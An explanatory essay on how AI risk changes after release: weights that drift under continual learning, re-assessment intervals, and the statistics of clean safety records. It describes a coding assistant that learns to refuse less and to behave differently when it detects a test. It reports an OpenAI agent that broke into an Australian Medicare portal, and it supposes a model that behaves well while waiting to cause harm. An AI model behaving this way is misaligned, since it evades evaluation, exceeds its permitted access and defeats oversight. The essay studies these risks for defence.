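How high the risk peaks depends mainly on whether defenders can repair the weakness faster than attackers learn to exploit it. Software companies can distribute a repair within days, though hospitals and power stations may take years to install it. Defenders cannot patch the human body against a new pathogen in the same way, and vaccines take time to develop and produce. A model that finds new flaws also stays dangerous for longer than one that exploits a fixed list, because new software keeps giving it targets. Defenders learn much more from attacks they can see. Fraud that empties bank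 accounts prompts a quick response, while data theft may continue unnoticed for years.

How risk changes over time also depends on who controls the model. A narrow hosted assistant with a stable group of users and a supplier who keeps repairing its filters may well become safer. A broadly capable model with publicly available weights is more likely to become riskier at first, since attackers can work on it freely and only the outside world can adapt.

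Calculating such a path would be better than guessing it, but Jackson and colleagues found that most current risk models are snapshots of one likely attack against one assumed defence. They doubt that a single representative attack can describe even one year. Building the changes into the model adds many more numbers for experts to estimate. A risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated. If each parameter had a separate value for each quarter of a year, there would be 40 parameters and 780 pairs. The alternative is to keep the risk model simple and revise it often, but participants in the workshop worried that the field doesn't have the resources to keep up.

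### Systems that learn in use

Some systems change their own weights while people use them, so p in the formula for expected harm also needs a subscript t. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) calls these weight changes continual learning and distinguishes them from memory. A system with memory looks up a stored note and adds it to the input, so someone can delete a harmful note. But if a system has learned something harmful by changing its weights, nobody knows how to remove it reliably.

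The essay's example is a coding assistant that learns from whether users accept its suggestions. Before release, it refuses to write malicious software. Some users object to refusals and say they are security professionals. Most of them are telling the truth, so the assistant learns that giving in usually satisfies the user, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. This happens without anyone attacking it, and the few malicious users benefit from what it learned from the honest ones. The assistant may also pick up knowledge about attacks from conversations with real security researchers, or learn to be more careful when a conversation resembles a test.

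Safety training is especially exposed to this because the model stores it in the same weights as everything else, so new learning can overwrite what the model learned about refusing. Continual testing doesn't fully solve the problem, since the model may also learn from the tests and get better at passing them.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes several remedies, none of them fully developed. Developers could log what the model learns, or store its safety behaviour in a part of the model that doesn't change. They could also limit how far the model may drift from the version that was tested, and test it again when it nears that limit. A little further training can undo refusals, so a small change in the weights can make a large difference to safety. A limit on changes in behaviour, such as the refusal rate on a fixed set of requests, would therefore be more informative than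 a limit on changes in the weights, provided that the model never learns from those requests. The Initiative also hopes for tools that check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal are still intact, but existing methods are mostly used to study models that don't change.

The risk from a model can change while its weights stay frozen, through new users, attacks and tools. In January 2026 the essay said that learning in use had not reached the most advanced models at scale and was probably still some way off. It also said that an evaluation of a frozen model remains valid until the next update, which is true of the model's outputs to the test inputs but not of the risk.

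The essay also claims that current regulation assumes a clear line between development and deployment. The EU AI Act is a partial exception. It requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, but if the system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This works if the provider can predict what its system will learn, which is difficult with the coding assistant.

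### How often to assess again

Researchers have proposed repeating the risk assessment of a released model since at least 2023. One suggestion was to run a shorter assessment about every three months, and before any large update, to account for new ways to get more capability out of the model. In the same year, O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to monitor their models continuously and decide in advance which events should lead them to restrict a model, much as security teams do for computer networks.

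Current European rules combine regular reviews with updates when circumstances change. The AI Act describes risk management for high-risk systems as a continuous process with regular reviews. Under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, a company has to update its report on a model with systemic risk when it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Reasons could include new tools, new uses or a serious incident. For its most capable models, the company must also send an update at least every six months, but it may skip this if the model hasn't changed. That exemption makes sense for risks that come from the weights. For other risks, an update then depends on the company noticing that something outside the model has changed, which a regular review would help it do.

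The jailbreak simulation suggests a way to choose the interval. Suppose checks take place at intervals of I, a response takes time r, and the risk would take time d to reach the limit after the worst plausible failure. A jailbreak could appear just after a check, so the developer needs

$$I + r < d$$

With d at three months and r at one month, the checks have to be less than two months apart. Quarterly checks would be too rare, and so would the six-monthly updates if the company relied on them alone. In the example with a $20 million limit, where d is about ten days, a developer that takes a month to respond would be too slow however often it checked. It would have to respond faster or start with the risk further below the limit.

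The hospital's risks mostly change more slowly, and it can tie many of its checks to events. It should test the assistant again when the dosing guidance changes, when a new ward starts to use it, or when the supplier replaces the model. Scheduled checks are more useful for changes that nobody announces, such as a pharmacist reading the answers a little less carefully every month. To detect this, the hospital could add a few deliberately wrong answers to the pharmacist's queue each month and count how many the pharmacist approves, as long as someone removes them before they reach a nurse.

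## What a record of safe use can show

At the rates in the hospital example, the assistant causes about 0.05 deaths a year. The chance of a first year without a death is 95% at this rate, and still 61% if the true rate is ten times higher. A hospital that thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should, after such a year, raise its probability for the lower rate only from 50% to 0.951 / (0.951 + 0.607), or 61%.

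The calculation uses Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior, which is how plausible each possible risk seemed before the record began. It multiplies each prior probability by the chance of seeing such a record at that risk, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

### From n safe tasks to the next one

Suppose an observer knows nothing about an agent except that it has completed n tasks without a harmful event. Let p be the probability that a task ends safely. A uniform prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n safe tasks, the probability density of p becomes (n + 1)p<sup>n</sup>, which favours values close to 1. The probability that the next m tasks are all safe is the average of p<sup>m</sup> over this density:

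$$\int_0^1 p^m\,(n+1)\,p^n\,dp = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

For the next task alone, m is 1 and the probability of no harm is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For the next n + 1 tasks, it is exactly one half. After 10,000 safe tasks, the next one is therefore 99.99% likely to be safe, but there is a 50% chance of at least one harmful event in the next 10,001 tasks and a 91% chance in the next 100,000.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, derive a similar rule for running time. If a program has run for t hours without failing, an observer with no other information should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To give a program an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, the observer would therefore need a record of failure-free running that is already a billion hours long, or about 114,000 years.

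### What the observer believed beforehand

The uniform prior is a strange belief to hold about a real product, since it gives even odds that the system fails at more than half of its tasks. Other priors lead to very different conclusions from the same 10,000 safe tasks:

| Prior belief about the risk per task | Next 10,001 tasks all safe | Next million all safe |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 100%, equally plausible | 50% | 1% |
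| Exactly 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.005% |
| Zero or 1 in 100,000, with even odds | 95% | 52.5% |
| Zero or anything from 0 to 100%, with even odds | 99.995% | 99.99% |

The near-certainty in the last row that the system can't fail depends on a prior that assigned very little probability to risks between zero and frequent failure. The 10,000 safe tasks rule out frequent failure, so perfection is almost the only possibility left. When the alternative is a risk of 1 in 100,000, the same record raises the probability of perfection only from 50% to 52.5%.

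A language model's query risk is rarely zero, but the system around it can have zero query risk for a particular harm if it has no tool or permission that would let it do that harm.

Littlewood and Strigini show how much of the final confidence can come from the prior. They imagine a program that is required to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and a 1,000-hour test that finds no failure. They calculate that one observer who believes the program has that even chance after the test must already have put the chance at 45.8% before it, so the test added 4.2 percentage points.

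### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating at that limit for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to test for a comparable requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. The mean time to failure would be

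$$\frac{10}{-\ln(1-10^{-9})} \approx 10^{10}\text{ hours}$$

Testers running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies would cut the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate.

Repairing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement may save testers little time, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Each later repair therefore takes more testing and improves the program less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over five repairs. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

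Voting among several separately written programs also helps less than one might expect, because the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two language models that check each other's answers might fail together in the same way.

Language models are easier to test in bulk than flight software because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli also allow for faster testing. If a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes only 1.3 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that faster computers have made much longer tests feasible. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the program that checks the answers is correct. For a language model, that program is usually an automated judge, whose errors can easily outnumber the model's failures.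 Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, a claim some people who cite them attribute to them. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the probability of getting through a mile without a death and C is the confidence required, the number of miles is

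$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx \frac{-2.996}{-1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275\text{ million}$$

This is the 3/n rule, solved for n. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

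In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the report cites neither of the 1993 papers. Another contributor objected that the report considers only a car's mileage, although nobody would build a car without other grounds for thinking it safe. On this view, the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had.

Driverless mileage has almost reached the RAND figure. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. The benchmark has also hardly changed. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles.

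But Waymo's record includes a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so this one counts too. With one death, the 2.996 in the calculation becomes 4.744, and the distance required rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo's miles also come from city streets, while the national rate covers all roads.

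The record is much better evidence about injuries, which are more common. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. IIHS, the US insurers' research institute, found 81% fewer in a separate study of 50 million Waymo miles. But Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes IIHS president David Harkey as warning that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

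### An unchanged system and similar tasks

A clean record supports a forecast only if the system stays the same and its future tasks resemble its past ones. Someone must also have been able to notice any failure, and every kind of failure must already have had a chance to occur. All of these conditions are hard to meet with language models.

Suppose an assistant has completed a million tasks safely, but its supplier has replaced the model nine times, so each of the ten versions handled 100,000. Pooling the tasks gives an upper bound on the risk of 3 in a million. The current version's own record gives a bound ten times higher, 3 in 100,000. Pooling makes sense if the versions are alike in the ways that matter, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity even for conventional software. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, which can make the program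 worse by any amount.

The supplier's history may add some confidence. If its first nine models all proved acceptable and nothing else is known, the formula gives the tenth a 10/11 chance, or 91%, of being acceptable. That is far too low for a system that could cause a disaster.

The tasks may change because the record is good. A company that has let an agent draft invoices for a year without trouble may let it pay them, and a nurse who has never caught the hospital assistant in an error may stop checking its doses. In both cases the record is little evidence about the new use, because it covers only drafts in the first case and only checked doses in the second.

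### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the incident, based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

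OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there read it the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

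Suppose Services Australia had been counting the days since an AI agent last broke into one of its systems, and the count stood at 100 on 18 June. By 9 September it would have reached 183, even though an agent had broken in only 82 days earlier.

Late detection also weakens a record that really is clean. If failures take 83 days to come to light, as this one did for the Australian government, nobody can yet say whether the most recent 83 days were safe. Let T be the length of the record in days, L the delay, and d the share of failures that anyone ever discovers. The record is then worth about as much as a perfectly observed one of length

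$$T_{\text{eff}} = d\,(T-L)$$

If people take 83 days to discover a failure, a clean record of 180 days counts as 97 days of evidence. If they also discover only half of all failures, it counts as 48.5 days, and the upper bound on the chance of a failure per day is about 6%, compared with about 1.7% if all 180 days counted. If nobody would ever notice a failure, even a very long record is no evidence of safety.

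One breach can't establish a typical delay, and this agent wasn't a public product. But the agent left traces that OpenAI could find later. When someone takes a wrong dose at home on a chatbot's advice, there may be nothing to connect the illness with the advice.

### Failures that wait for an opportunity

Some harms are possible only in unusual circumstances, for example when an agent comes across a password that gives it control of a bank's payment system. Suppose this happens in 1 task in 100,000. A record of a million safe tasks then contains about ten such opportunities, and only those ten show how the agent behaves when it has one. Even though it misused none of them, the 95% confidence limit still allows it to misuse up to 26% of such opportunities. As with triggers that are absent from tests, the large number of ordinary tasks doesn't lower this limit.

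A model might also behave well because it is waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm. Until that opportunity arises, it would produce the same clean record as a harmless model, so by Bayes' rule the record does not change the odds between the two.

### What monitoring and staged release add

Developers can reply that they could release a system to a few users first, monitor it closely, and expand access only while they record no safety failures.

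Monitoring raises the share of failures that are discovered (d) and shortens the delay before discovery (L). If a developer discovers 90% of failures within three days, a clean record of 180 days counts as about 159 days of evidence instead of 48.5. Monitors can also record near misses, such as attempts that a safeguard blocked. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they give earlier warning, though the number to expect for each disaster may be unknown.

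Staged release limits harm by letting the developer stop after the first failure. With a uniform prior, the expected number of harmful events in the next m tasks, after n safe ones, is m/(n + 2). After 10,000 safe tasks, a developer should expect about 0.1 harmful events if it allows another 1,000 tasks, and about 100 if it allows a million. Dividing the million tasks into stages does not change the chance of completing them all safely, which is about 1%. Stages help only if the developer learns of a failure in time to stop. If each stage lasts a month and failures take 83 days to surface, the developer will have expanded the release two or three more times before it finds out.

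When a single failure would be catastrophic, stopping after the first one is too late. Littlewood and Strigini suggest instead designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on such dependable software. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needs a lower risk than that, it needs separate protection. Similarly, a bank could enforce a spending limit on an agent that pays invoices, so that the company's losses stay bounded even if the agent's clean record is misleading.
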